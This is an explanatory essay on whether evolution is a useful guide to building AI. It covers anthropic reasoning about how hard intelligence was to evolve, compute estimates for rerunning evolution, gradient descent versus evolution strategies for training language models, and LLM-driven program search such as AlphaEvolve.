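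The objection works only if the universe is large enough for very improbable things to happen somewhere. If each of the million planets had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing intelligence, it would almost certainly arise on none of them, and the fact that it did arise would count against the hard hypothesis.

Philosophers also disagree about the reasoning. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, a person should reason as if randomly chosen from all observers of some kind, such as intelligent beings, which gives even odds in the example. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that a person's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The easy hypothesis has 500,000 times as many planets with observers, so the odds become 500,000 to 1 in its favour, as for the astronomer.

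In Shulman and Bostrom's own hard case, which is much more extreme, intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1,000 planets that have life. The Self-Indication Assumption then favours the easy hypothesis so strongly that no realistic evidence from biology could outweigh it. The same assumption implies that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to there being infinitely many observers like us should be certain that there are. That is a lot to conclude from one's own existence, so the argument is stronger if it also works without this assumption.

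Luck matters much less to engineers who copy the result of evolution than to those who copy the process, because the human brain exists and people can study it, however improbable it was. Chalmers argues separately that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. The selection effect doesn't weaken that argument, but simulating a brain requires far more knowledge of brains than anyone has.

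### Crows and octopuses

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence arose once, among the observers' own ancestors, so other animals provide better evidence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, which people did not need in order to exist. If it seems equally likely beforehand that echolocation arises on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

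Several animals evolved considerable intelligence after their ancestors had separated from ours.

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, use of tools |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, deceiving thieves about hidden food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Use of tools, a sense of number |

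The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Evolution therefore produced memory and tool use from that starting point at least twice, which is good evidence that doing so did not require a one-in-a-billion accident.

The evidence is weaker if the octopus brain works on different principles that could never lead to human abilities. Similarly, a chess program beats people at chess, but nobody can develop it into a program that does everything else. The different lineages also share whatever luck came before they separated. Eyes evolved in many forms, but all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the ancestor may likewise have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. They also say nerve cells evolved only once, though some biologists now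 think that comb jellies evolved theirs separately.

No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so crows and octopuses can't show that the last stage was easy. The lack of a second case doesn't show that it was hard either, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. People have already driven many species to extinction and now occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user.

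### How late intelligence came

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of intelligence's evolution on Earth suggests it was lucky to evolve here at all. It took over four billion years, and the expanding Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in a little more than another billion. Nothing in biology suggests that intelligence should typically take about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. If it typically took much less time, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer, and that most planets like Earth become uninhabitable before it evolves.

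But timing also limits how many such strokes of luck there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson compared evolution to a person who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, where we hear only about the people who succeed. Even if one lock may take a million years on average, the rare people who succeed spend no longer on it than on the other hard locks, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. Each hard lock takes up a roughly equal share of the hour, and about as much time is left after the last one.

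Earth has used about 4.4 of its 5.5 billion habitable years, or 80%. In the simplest version of this model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps within a given time grows as the *n*th power of that time. So among planets that complete all the steps while still habitable, a fraction 0.8^*n* finish at least as early as Earth did.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
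|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | About 1 in 5 billion |

Under this model, a handful of hard steps fits well, but not a hundred. According to Shulman and Bostrom, it is also very likely under the model that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. These limits depend on the estimate that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. If some other event would have ended its habitability sooner, more hard steps are possible.

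The first living cell may well have been one of the hard steps, but engineers do not have to repeat it, because their machines run on electricity and need no metabolism. The evidence from animals and from timing is strongest against the claim that intelligence was extremely hard to evolve after nervous systems appeared, which is the period that matters most for AI. The evidence doesn't rule that claim out, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that human-level intelligence may still have been exceedingly hard to evolve.

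### What selection can learn

Life on Earth is only one example of what selection can produce. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what selection can do reliably with a feasible population and amount of time.

In his model, an organism faces situations described by *n* yes-or-no conditions, and its genes fix a rule for when to act. Some ideal rule, which the organism does not know, gives the best response in every situation. The organism's performance is the share of situations in which it agrees with the ideal minus the share in which it disagrees, so it lies between −1 and 1. In each generation, a limited number of mutants face a limited number of situations. Selection keeps a mutant that does clearly better than its parent or, if none does, one that does about as well.

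A class of ideal rules is *evolvable* if this process almost certainly brings performance close to 1 with feasible resources, whichever rule in the class is the ideal. Resources are feasible if the numbers of generations, mutants and situations grow no faster than some fixed power of *n* and of the accuracy required. For 100 conditions, *n*³ is a million, while 2^*n* is about 10^30.

Valiant proved that rules of the form "act when all of these conditions hold" are evolvable if every combination of conditions is equally common. For example, the ideal rule might be to act when both *a* and *b* hold, while the organism now acts whenever *a* holds.

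| Rule | Agrees with the ideal | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Act when *a* holds (the current rule) | 75% | 0.5 |
| Act when *a* and *b* hold | 100% | 1 |
| Act when *a* and *c* hold | 75% | 0.5 |
| Act when *c* holds | 50% | 0 |
| Always act | 25% | −0.5 |

The mutant that adds *b* does better than all the others, so selection keeps it. With more conditions, reaching the ideal takes more steps, but the scores still lead towards it.

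Some other rules are not evolvable, such as acting when an odd number of certain conditions hold. With 100 conditions to choose from, there are 2^100 such rules, one for each possible set of conditions, and any of them could be the ideal. Whatever rule an organism follows, the squares of its performances against all these ideals add up to exactly 1, so its performance can differ from zero by 0.01 or more against at most 10,000 of them. Against nearly all the others, every mutant scores almost exactly zero, and no feasible number of trials can show which mutant is better. This holds for every way of writing the rules and every scheme of mutation.

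People can easily use algebra to work out which conditions count in such a rule, and slightly more than 100 correct examples are usually enough. On this problem, a human method beats selection by an astronomical factor, which supports the premise that engineers can improve on evolution.

Valiant also proved that a computer can learn every evolvable class from examples with feasible resources. Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 that evolution in this model is exactly as powerful as a learner that is told only approximately how well its guesses match the right answers. Selection is thus a restricted form of learning, and engineers have stronger forms. But work that is feasible in this mathematical sense can still be far more than any real computer could do. An engineer also needs a source of right answers, which in nature came from survival.

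Valiant's definition of evolvability requires success to be almost certain, so success that depends on luck doesn't count. A proof that the human brain's abilities are evolvable in this sense would support the disputed assumption without relying on Earth's history. Nobody has such a proof, because nobody can write down the ideal rule for an intelligent creature.

### The price of repeating evolution

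Even if evolution did not need much luck, repeating it might take too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the amount from the number of nerve cells a computer would have to simulate. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many nerve cells as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24, which they raised to 10^25 to cover all other animals. Simulating one cell for one second takes from about one operation to ten billion, depending on the level of detail.

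Ajeya Cotra made a simpler estimate for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She assumed that the typical ancestor over the whole period was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that the population was about 10^21.

| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at one time | 10^25 nerve cells | 10^21 animals |
| Operations per second for each | 1 to 10^10 | 10^4 |
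| Seconds of evolution | 3 × 10^16 (a billion years) | 10^16 |
| Total operations | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 10^41 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to perform 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second to finish the computation in one year. Their inputs give a lower figure nearer 10^34, and the totals in the table are calculated from those inputs. The fastest computer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and they calculated that even another century of hardware progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

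Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection used much of its power on contests between immune systems and parasites, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom said that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, and that they had no good basis for choosing among these figures. However, neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. An abstract world might be good enough, but simulating one accurately to the molecule would take an infeasible amount of computation.

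Cotra said she had spent less time on this estimate than on her others. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests 1.8 × 10^40 operations as an alternative upper bound, which is a small change on this scale. Cotra used the evolutionary total as the highest of several guesses about how much computing it would take to train an AI system that would transform the economy. She put the chance at about 90% that this much computing or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. One reason was AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Training it took less computing than one second of evolution, so by that measure it should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

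### Able machines at a far lower price

Of all training runs on record, the one for GPT-6 Astra, a language model OpenAI released in September 2026, used the most computation. The research nonprofit Epoch AI estimates that it took 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to Our World in Data. Cotra's figure for evolution is about 100 trillion times as large. At her rate of 10^25 operations per second, evolution performed as many operations as the training run in about a minute and a half.

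The estimate is uncertain. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI allows for errors of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction, depending on the evidence, and many of the newest leading models have no figure. But even an error of a factor of 31 would leave the evolutionary total trillions of times larger.

Computing on the scale of evolution remains far out of reach. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that pace it would reach 10^41 operations in 22 years, but the pace cannot last that long without vastly more efficient hardware. Chips of the mid-2020s perform a few trillion operations per joule, so 10^41 operations on them would take as much energy as humanity now uses in tens of millions of years.

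GPT-6 Astra is much more capable than an animal at what people usually count as intellectual tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. The model's abilities are uneven, though. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks it first in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. OpenAI's agents still fail at many of their research tasks. Shulman and Bostrom defined human-level AI as matching people in virtually all domains, and no current system does that.

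Still, these systems make the evolutionary argument less important. In 2012 animals were the only examples of general intelligence, so people had to ask what evolution implied about machines. Now the machines themselves are more direct evidence that much of what people do with their minds can be produced with far fewer than 10^41 operations. The version of the argument that leaves the method open has largely proved right. Rerunning evolution looks no more practical than it did in 2012, but engineers did not need it, because they trained neural networks by a method that computes how to adjust each number in the network instead of waiting for helpful random mutations.

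Engineers also improved their methods faster than Cotra expected. She assumed training would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the main error in her forecast, which centred on the 2050s, to this underestimate. Natural selection has no comparable way to redesign itself within a few years.

The modest resources needed for training are much weaker evidence about whether intelligence was hard to evolve. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and the minute and a half leaves out the evolution and the thousands of years of culture that produced it. Like Turing's talking wolves, they start out in a community that already has speech. The success of fairly simple learning methods is some evidence that intelligence is not an extremely unusual design. But those methods could work even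 if intelligence had evolved on only one planet in 10^1,000, because its inhabitants could still write books and train a machine on them.

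## Why gradient descent, not evolution, trained today's models

Engineers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, trillions of times over. It picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but it still only continues whatever text it receives. In fine-tuning, developers show it examples of good answers and then reward it for producing good answers of its own. For conversation, the reward often comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from a computer that checks the answer or runs the program.

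Learning from such rewards is called reinforcement learning. In a widely used version, GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the wording of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

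### Current training and the child machine

This has a good deal in common with Turing's plan for a child machine.

| | Turing's plan | Current language models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Little mechanism, mostly blank | A general network filled with random numbers |
| Main source of knowledge | Instruction in some language | Text that people wrote for other purposes |
| Use of rewards | To teach the machine to obey orders | To teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems |
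| What the teacher understands | The pupil's behaviour, but little of what goes on inside | Much the same, although developers can print out every number |
| Amount of teaching | About as much as for a child | Roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears |
| How the machine changes | Rewards fix random choices, and an experimenter improves the design | A computer calculates a change to every number |

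The figure for the amount of text compares the about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train Meta's 2024 Llama 3 models with the perhaps 100 million words a child has heard by age thirteen.

The order of training also differs from Turing's plan, which started with rewards. Language models learn language first, without rewards from a teacher. This works better partly because rewards convey very little information, as Turing recognised, while ordinary text supplies the correct next word at every step.

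Turing expected a taught machine to make mistakes without being coached to make them, because learned processes do not give completely certain results, and "if they did they could not be unlearnt". Language models do sometimes get sums wrong that a pocket calculator gets right.

The part of Turing's plan that resembles evolution survives in research on model design, where researchers train small models with different designs and keep the changes that improve learning. But once a training run starts, there is usually only one model, and the computer has to calculate how to change it. Gradient descent provides a general rule for doing this, which Turing did not have.

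### Following the slope

Suppose a model predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a number *w* and adding a number *b*. These two adjustable numbers, called parameters, start at 1 and 0. A ride of 2 kilometres cost 7 euros, but the model predicts 2 euros, so its squared error is 5² = 25.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the error rises as its parameter rises. Here the slope for *w* is 2 × (prediction − fare) × distance, or −20. The slope for *b* is 2 × (prediction − fare), or −10. Both are negative, so raising either parameter reduces the error. Gradient descent moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, here by 0.05 times the size of its slope, and then calculates the slopes again.

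| Step | *w* | *b* | Prediction | Squared error | Slope for *w* | Slope for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 2 | 25 | −20 | −10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.25 | −10 | −5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 5.75 | 1.56 | −5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.875 | 6.375 | 0.39 | −2.5 | −1.25 |

The parameters approach 3 euros per kilometre plus a fixed charge of 1 euro. Many other pairs would fit a single ride, so in practice training uses many rides and averages their slopes.

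A language model learns in the same way with billions of parameters. Its error is small when it gives a high probability to the piece of text that comes next. Backpropagation works backwards from this error through the network's layers and computes all the slopes at once. This takes about twice as much computation as running the model, however many parameters there are. Finding the slopes by testing one parameter at a time would take 7 billion runs for a 7-billion-parameter model.

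Backpropagation needs an error that changes smoothly with the parameters. The probabilities used in pretraining change this way, but a reward for a right answer does not, because a tiny change to one parameter usually leaves the answer the same. GRPO avoids this problem by calculating how each answer's probability changes with the parameters and using the rewards only to decide which probabilities to raise. Reinforcement learning therefore involves trial and error, but it tries out different answers rather than different parameters, which are still adjusted by gradient descent.

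### Estimating the slope by random trials

An evolution strategy varies the parameters themselves and needs only a score for each altered model. Rechenberg and Schwefel had used such methods on hinges and metal rings. The modern form, which Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied to neural networks at OpenAI, estimates the gradient of the score as

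(1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) · ε]

Here θ is the list of parameters, and ε is an equally long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve around zero. The number σ sets the size of the changes, F is the score of the altered model, and E is the average over many trials. The computer makes many slightly altered copies of the model, multiplies each change by the score it led to, and averages the results. Changes that led to high scores outweigh those that led to low ones, and the computer shifts the original parameters in the direction of this average.

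The taxi model shows that this works. Let the score be minus the squared error, σ be 0.1, and, for simplicity, each random number be 1 or −1.

| ε for *w* and *b* | Prediction | Score | Score × ε for *w* | Score × ε for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2.3 | −22.09 | −22.09 | −22.09 |
| −1, −1 | 1.7 | −28.09 | 28.09 | 28.09 |
| 1, −1 | 2.1 | −24.01 | −24.01 | 24.01 |
| −1, 1 | 1.9 | −26.01 | 26.01 | −26.01 |
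| Average | | | 2 | 1 |

Dividing the averages by σ gives 20 and 10. These are the slopes from calculus with the sign reversed, because a higher score means a smaller error. When σ is small, an evolution strategy therefore follows the gradient without calculating it.

Salimans and colleagues trained networks this way to play 51 Atari video games and compared them with published results for a reinforcement learning method. The evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It needed three to ten times as much playing experience to match the other method on most games, but less computation for each game because it did not use backpropagation. The results were respectable, but the networks in such experiments had at most a few million parameters.

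### The price of dimension

The four trials in the taxi example covered every combination of raising and lowering two parameters. A million parameters have 2^1,000,000 combinations, so any practical number of trials covers almost none of them.

Nearly all of a random change to a large model is sideways, at right angles to the gradient. Averaging over *N* trials helps because the useful parts add up while the sideways parts point in different directions and partly cancel. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate how much sideways movement remains in the simplest case, where the score rises steadily in one direction. With *d* parameters, each unit of useful movement comes with √((*d* − 1)/*N*) units of sideways movement. By Pythagoras's theorem, the alignment of the estimate with the true gradient is then about √(*N*/(*N* + *d*)), where 1 means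 the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

| Trials | Parameters | Alignment | Sideways movement per useful unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.71 | 1 |
| 30 | 7 billion | 0.00007 | 15,000 |

For a model with 7 billion parameters, an evolution strategy would have to run 7 billion altered copies in a single step to estimate the gradient with a cosine similarity of even 0.71 to the true one. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for that step's examples with about as much computation as three runs of the model. This is the main reason developers use gradient descent for pretraining, where the error has a slope and the model still has nearly everything to learn.

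### When few directions matter

The formula can greatly overstate the difficulty, because sideways movement does harm only if it affects the score. Salimans and colleagues explain this with a model that receives every input twice. If the taxi model had one parameter for the distance and another for a second copy of the distance, only the sum of the two parameters would affect the predicted fare. The computer could raise one and lower the other by the same amount without changing any prediction, so the extra parameter would not make the problem harder.

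Fine-tuning seems to be a problem of this kind. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) let a pretrained model with hundreds of millions of parameters change only along 200 randomly chosen directions. It still reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. If only 200 directions mattered, 30 trials would give an alignment of √(30/230), or about 0.36, within those directions.

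Pretraining appears to create this favourable situation. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made random changes to pretrained models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that the share of changes that improved performance on a given task rose with model size. They then tried a crude search, in which they made 5,000 random variants of a model, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by majority vote. With equal computing for training, this mostly matched GRPO and evolution strategies. The comparison somewhat favours the random search, because it combined answers from 50 variants while the GRPO models answered only once, and because part of the gain came from better formatting of the answers.

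Gan and Isola found that good solutions are so rare around an untrained model that finding one takes gradient descent or another method that improves step by step. Random search therefore works on trained models largely because gradient descent has already brought them close to many good solutions.

### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to fine-tune all the parameters of multi-billion-parameter language models with an evolution strategy. They used only 30 altered copies of the model per step, while earlier work on much smaller networks had often used 10,000 or more. The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the evolution strategy raised accuracy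 by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO.

In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues replied in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, which compared evolution strategies with GRPO on two small models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases, usually by three or four points. Both groups tested the same two models on Countdown.

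| Accuracy on Countdown | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 16.8% |
| GRPO, Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 37.6% |
| Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 15.2% |

The GRPO results differ far more between the two groups than the evolution results do. Much of the advantage Qiu and colleagues reported therefore probably came from a weak version of GRPO, although they had searched for good settings. Differences in how the groups measured accuracy may also have contributed.

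Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged abilities the model already had. The model's score on an unrelated test of common sense fell by about 10% as training on Countdown continued, even after its Countdown score had stopped improving. With GRPO, the common sense score stayed stable. The evolution strategy moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO did.

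*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) made a more even comparison on a model with 4 billion parameters. After 300 steps, the evolution strategy was slightly ahead of GRPO on all four tasks, for example by 78.6% to 74.5% on Countdown. The paper also explains why the evolution strategy moves the parameters so far. A random walk of 100 steps with the settings used would move them a distance of √(0.00075² × 100 × 4 billion / 30), or about 87. The measured distance was 87.28, compared with 1 for GRPO. Nearly all the movement was therefore sideways, as the dimension argument predicts, but the small useful part was enough to learn the task.

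The wandering can harm a model's general knowledge. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Because of the wandering, *Hyper-ES (2026)* abandons unrestricted search and confines the random changes to a small set of directions that already reduce the error.

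### Learning from copies that are all worse

When Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, the original kept improving through long periods in which all 30 altered copies did worse than it did at every step. In natural selection, a population does not adapt when all its mutants are worse than their parents.

They explain that in a space with billions of dimensions, random changes all have almost exactly the same length, so they do roughly the same amount of general damage. Differences in the scores still indicate which changes point in a better direction. Averaging the 30 changes keeps the useful part and shrinks the rest by a factor of √30, about 5.5, and the model takes a small enough step to avoid most of the damage. Smaller random changes did produce some copies that beat the original, but training was slower because random noise in the scores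 hid the differences between copies. Following only the best copy, with its change scaled down to a normal step, improved the model less than using the average of all 30.

This kind of evolution strategy therefore has little in common with survival of the fittest, because the computer keeps none of the copies and uses their scores only to estimate a direction.

More copies helped only up to about 30 on this task, and even 30 may not be necessary. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning (2026)* attributes the apparent need for more copies to a common step that rescales the scores to a standard spread. With two copies, the rescaled scores are always 1 and −1, so a difference due to luck counts as much as a large improvement. Training with two copies collapsed with the rescaling and worked without it.

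By late 2026 the two methods were close on standard tests. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) refines the evolution strategy by weighting problems according to their difficulty and repeating selected ones. It averaged 73.53% on school mathematics problems across five models, against 73.26% for GRPO and 72.07% for the plain evolution strategy. Its 0.27-point lead over GRPO is too small to matter much, but it also took less time and memory than a version of GRPO designed to save memory.

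### Starting from random numbers

All these experiments began with a model that gradient descent had already trained. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) also tried pretraining a small language model by evolution alone.

Sarkar and colleagues first reduced the computation each trial takes. A layer of a large model may be a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, and changing each at random takes about 16.8 million random numbers. They instead draw one number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and change each parameter by the product of its row's and its column's number. This made training with many copies about a hundred times as fast for models with a billion parameters. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the random variation in the estimate for a table of this size.

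With up to 1,048,576 altered copies per step, the evolved model needed an average of 3.40 bits to encode each character of new text. A model of similar size trained by gradient descent did worse, at 3.58 bits, but evolution used about 180 times as many hours of computing. The comparison also favoured evolution, because the other model was trained with a basic form of gradient descent that works poorly for its type of network. Both models are far from useful, since large language models need less than one bit per character. The experiment shows that evolution can pretrain a language model, but it takes so much computing that few would choose it.

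### Where evolution has the advantage

Evolution strategies are easiest to justify when there is no gradient to calculate. The small model that Sarkar and colleagues pretrained stores its parameters as whole numbers between roughly −127 and 127, and backpropagation does not work directly on parameters that can change only in jumps. Another case is a score that depends on several separate answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know (2026)* describes training a model so that its answer to a question is consistent with its separate answer about whether it knows. Ordinary gradient training treats the two answers as unrelated examples, while an evolution strategy can score them together. Reinforcement learning can also use scores that have no gradient, so the advantage of evolution strategies is clearest when the model's own parameters can change only in jumps.

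The work is also easy to spread over many machines. If the machines are set up beforehand to generate the same random numbers, each can reconstruct the changes the others tried and has to send only its score. With gradient descent, the machines normally exchange a slope for every parameter, which may mean billions of numbers. Using evolution, Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated human figure to walk in 11 hours on one computer with 18 processor cores, and in 10 minutes on 80 such computers.

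Long tasks may favour evolution too. Reinforcement learning divides the credit for a result among all the choices that led to it, and its estimate becomes noisier as the number of choices grows. An evolution strategy gives the credit to one change in the parameters, however many choices followed from it. It also uses less memory, because it does not store the intermediate results that backpropagation needs. Sarkar and colleagues used an evolution strategy to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on hardware where GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, would have run out of memory, and raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%.

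No leading model is known to have come mainly from evolution. Qiu and colleagues called reinforcement learning the predominant choice for fine-tuning, and Abdi and colleagues described current fine-tuning methods as "exclusively gradient-based". Companies keep many details of their training secret, so some may use evolution strategies for particular tasks, but they are very unlikely to use them for pretraining. Even if the ratio of computing required were no worse for a large model than for the small one, evolving a model like GPT-6 Astra would take 180 times as much computing as the largest training run on record.

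## Evolution with a language model proposing the changes

Evolving a large language model from random numbers takes far too much computing, but evolving a program of a few hundred lines does not. Since 2023, researchers have evolved such programs by having a language model write the changes.

1. A person supplies a simple starting program and a test that runs any program and gives it a score.
2. The computer picks a parent from the programs it has stored, usually favouring high scores, and often adds a few others as inspiration.
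3. It sends these programs and their scores to a language model and asks for a better version.
4. It runs the new program, scores it and stores it.
5. It returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

### Five circles in a square

Suppose the task is to fit five non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The starting program places five equal circles on a 3 × 3 grid.

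| Program | Parent | What the test finds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: five circles of radius 1/6 on the grid | None | Valid | 0.833 |
| B: four circles of radius 0.25 in the corners, one of radius 0.15 in the middle | A | The middle circle overlaps the others | 0 |
| C: the same, with radius 0.1 in the middle | A | Valid | 1.1 |
| D: the same, but the program calculates the largest middle circle that fits | C | Valid | 1.1036 |

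Random edits would rarely get from A to C. Changing one character usually gives a program that does not run. Even a sensible single change fails, because enlarging the circles on the grid pushes them out of the square, and moving them without enlarging them leaves the score at 0.833. Minsky described the same difficulty. A language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so it can write a version that runs and make both changes at once.

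The model can also respond to the cause of a weakness, as Turing expected of his experimenter. If it reasons badly, as in program B, the test rejects the result and only one trial is lost. The model only proposes the changes, and an automatic test evaluates the results, whereas Turing's experimenter did both.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2023) announced the first well-known system of this kind, FunSearch. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to look for cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, chosen from a grid with three positions in each direction, where lines may wrap around the edges. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has 4 of the 9 points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found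 one with 512. The search evolved a short function that ranks the points, and a fixed program then added them in that order, skipping any that would put three in a line.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) presented FunSearch's successor in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals from a small model. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models to evolve whole files of up to hundreds of lines, and needs only thousands of proposals.

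Its best-known result concerns matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7, and using it twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years nobody found a method for ordinary numbers that took fewer than 49 and also extended to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and uses complex numbers.

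For this, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for multiplication methods, rather than the methods themselves. The starting program used ordinary gradient descent, and the language model rewrote its error measure, its settings and its use of random noise. One series of improvements took 15 mutations. A program's score depended on how few multiplications its best method needed and how many of its random starts reached that number, so the score could improve before the program set a record.

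Google also evolved a rule for choosing which machine in a data centre should run a job. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs even if its processors are idle. If a job would use a share *c* of a machine's free processors and a share *m* of its free memory, the rule scores the machine as −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*). Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3, since both shares are one half. A machine with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would leave it with plenty of memory but few processors to use it. The job goes to the first machine, which has the higher score. Across Google's data centres, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of all computing capacity.

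*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports trying AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on it in several. Georgiev and colleagues too mostly evolved search programs. With this approach, one slow call to the language model produces a program that can test millions of candidates in, say, 100 seconds.

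Expert advice made a large difference. On one problem in finite geometry, AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known construction until the researchers told it what size was possible, and then it found several that matched it. The researchers took up to a few hours, on average, to prepare a problem. But in the work behind *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

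Google has since used the system more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system cut the extra data that a large database writes by 20%. It also reports that the system helped a neural network find workable solutions to over 88% of power-grid problems, up from 14%. These are the company's own figures, and they do not show whether a simpler search would have done as well.

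### Which records still stand

Some of AlphaEvolve's records lasted less than a year.

| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices (lower is better) | 49 | 48, with complex numbers | 48, with fractions and whole numbers only |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.6340 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 |
| A bound in Fourier analysis, the "uncertainty inequality" (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3482 |

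Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) transformed AlphaEvolve's method so that it no longer needed complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) improved only the accuracy and still used 48 multiplications. The other two later results come from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026). *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, also matched or passed AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

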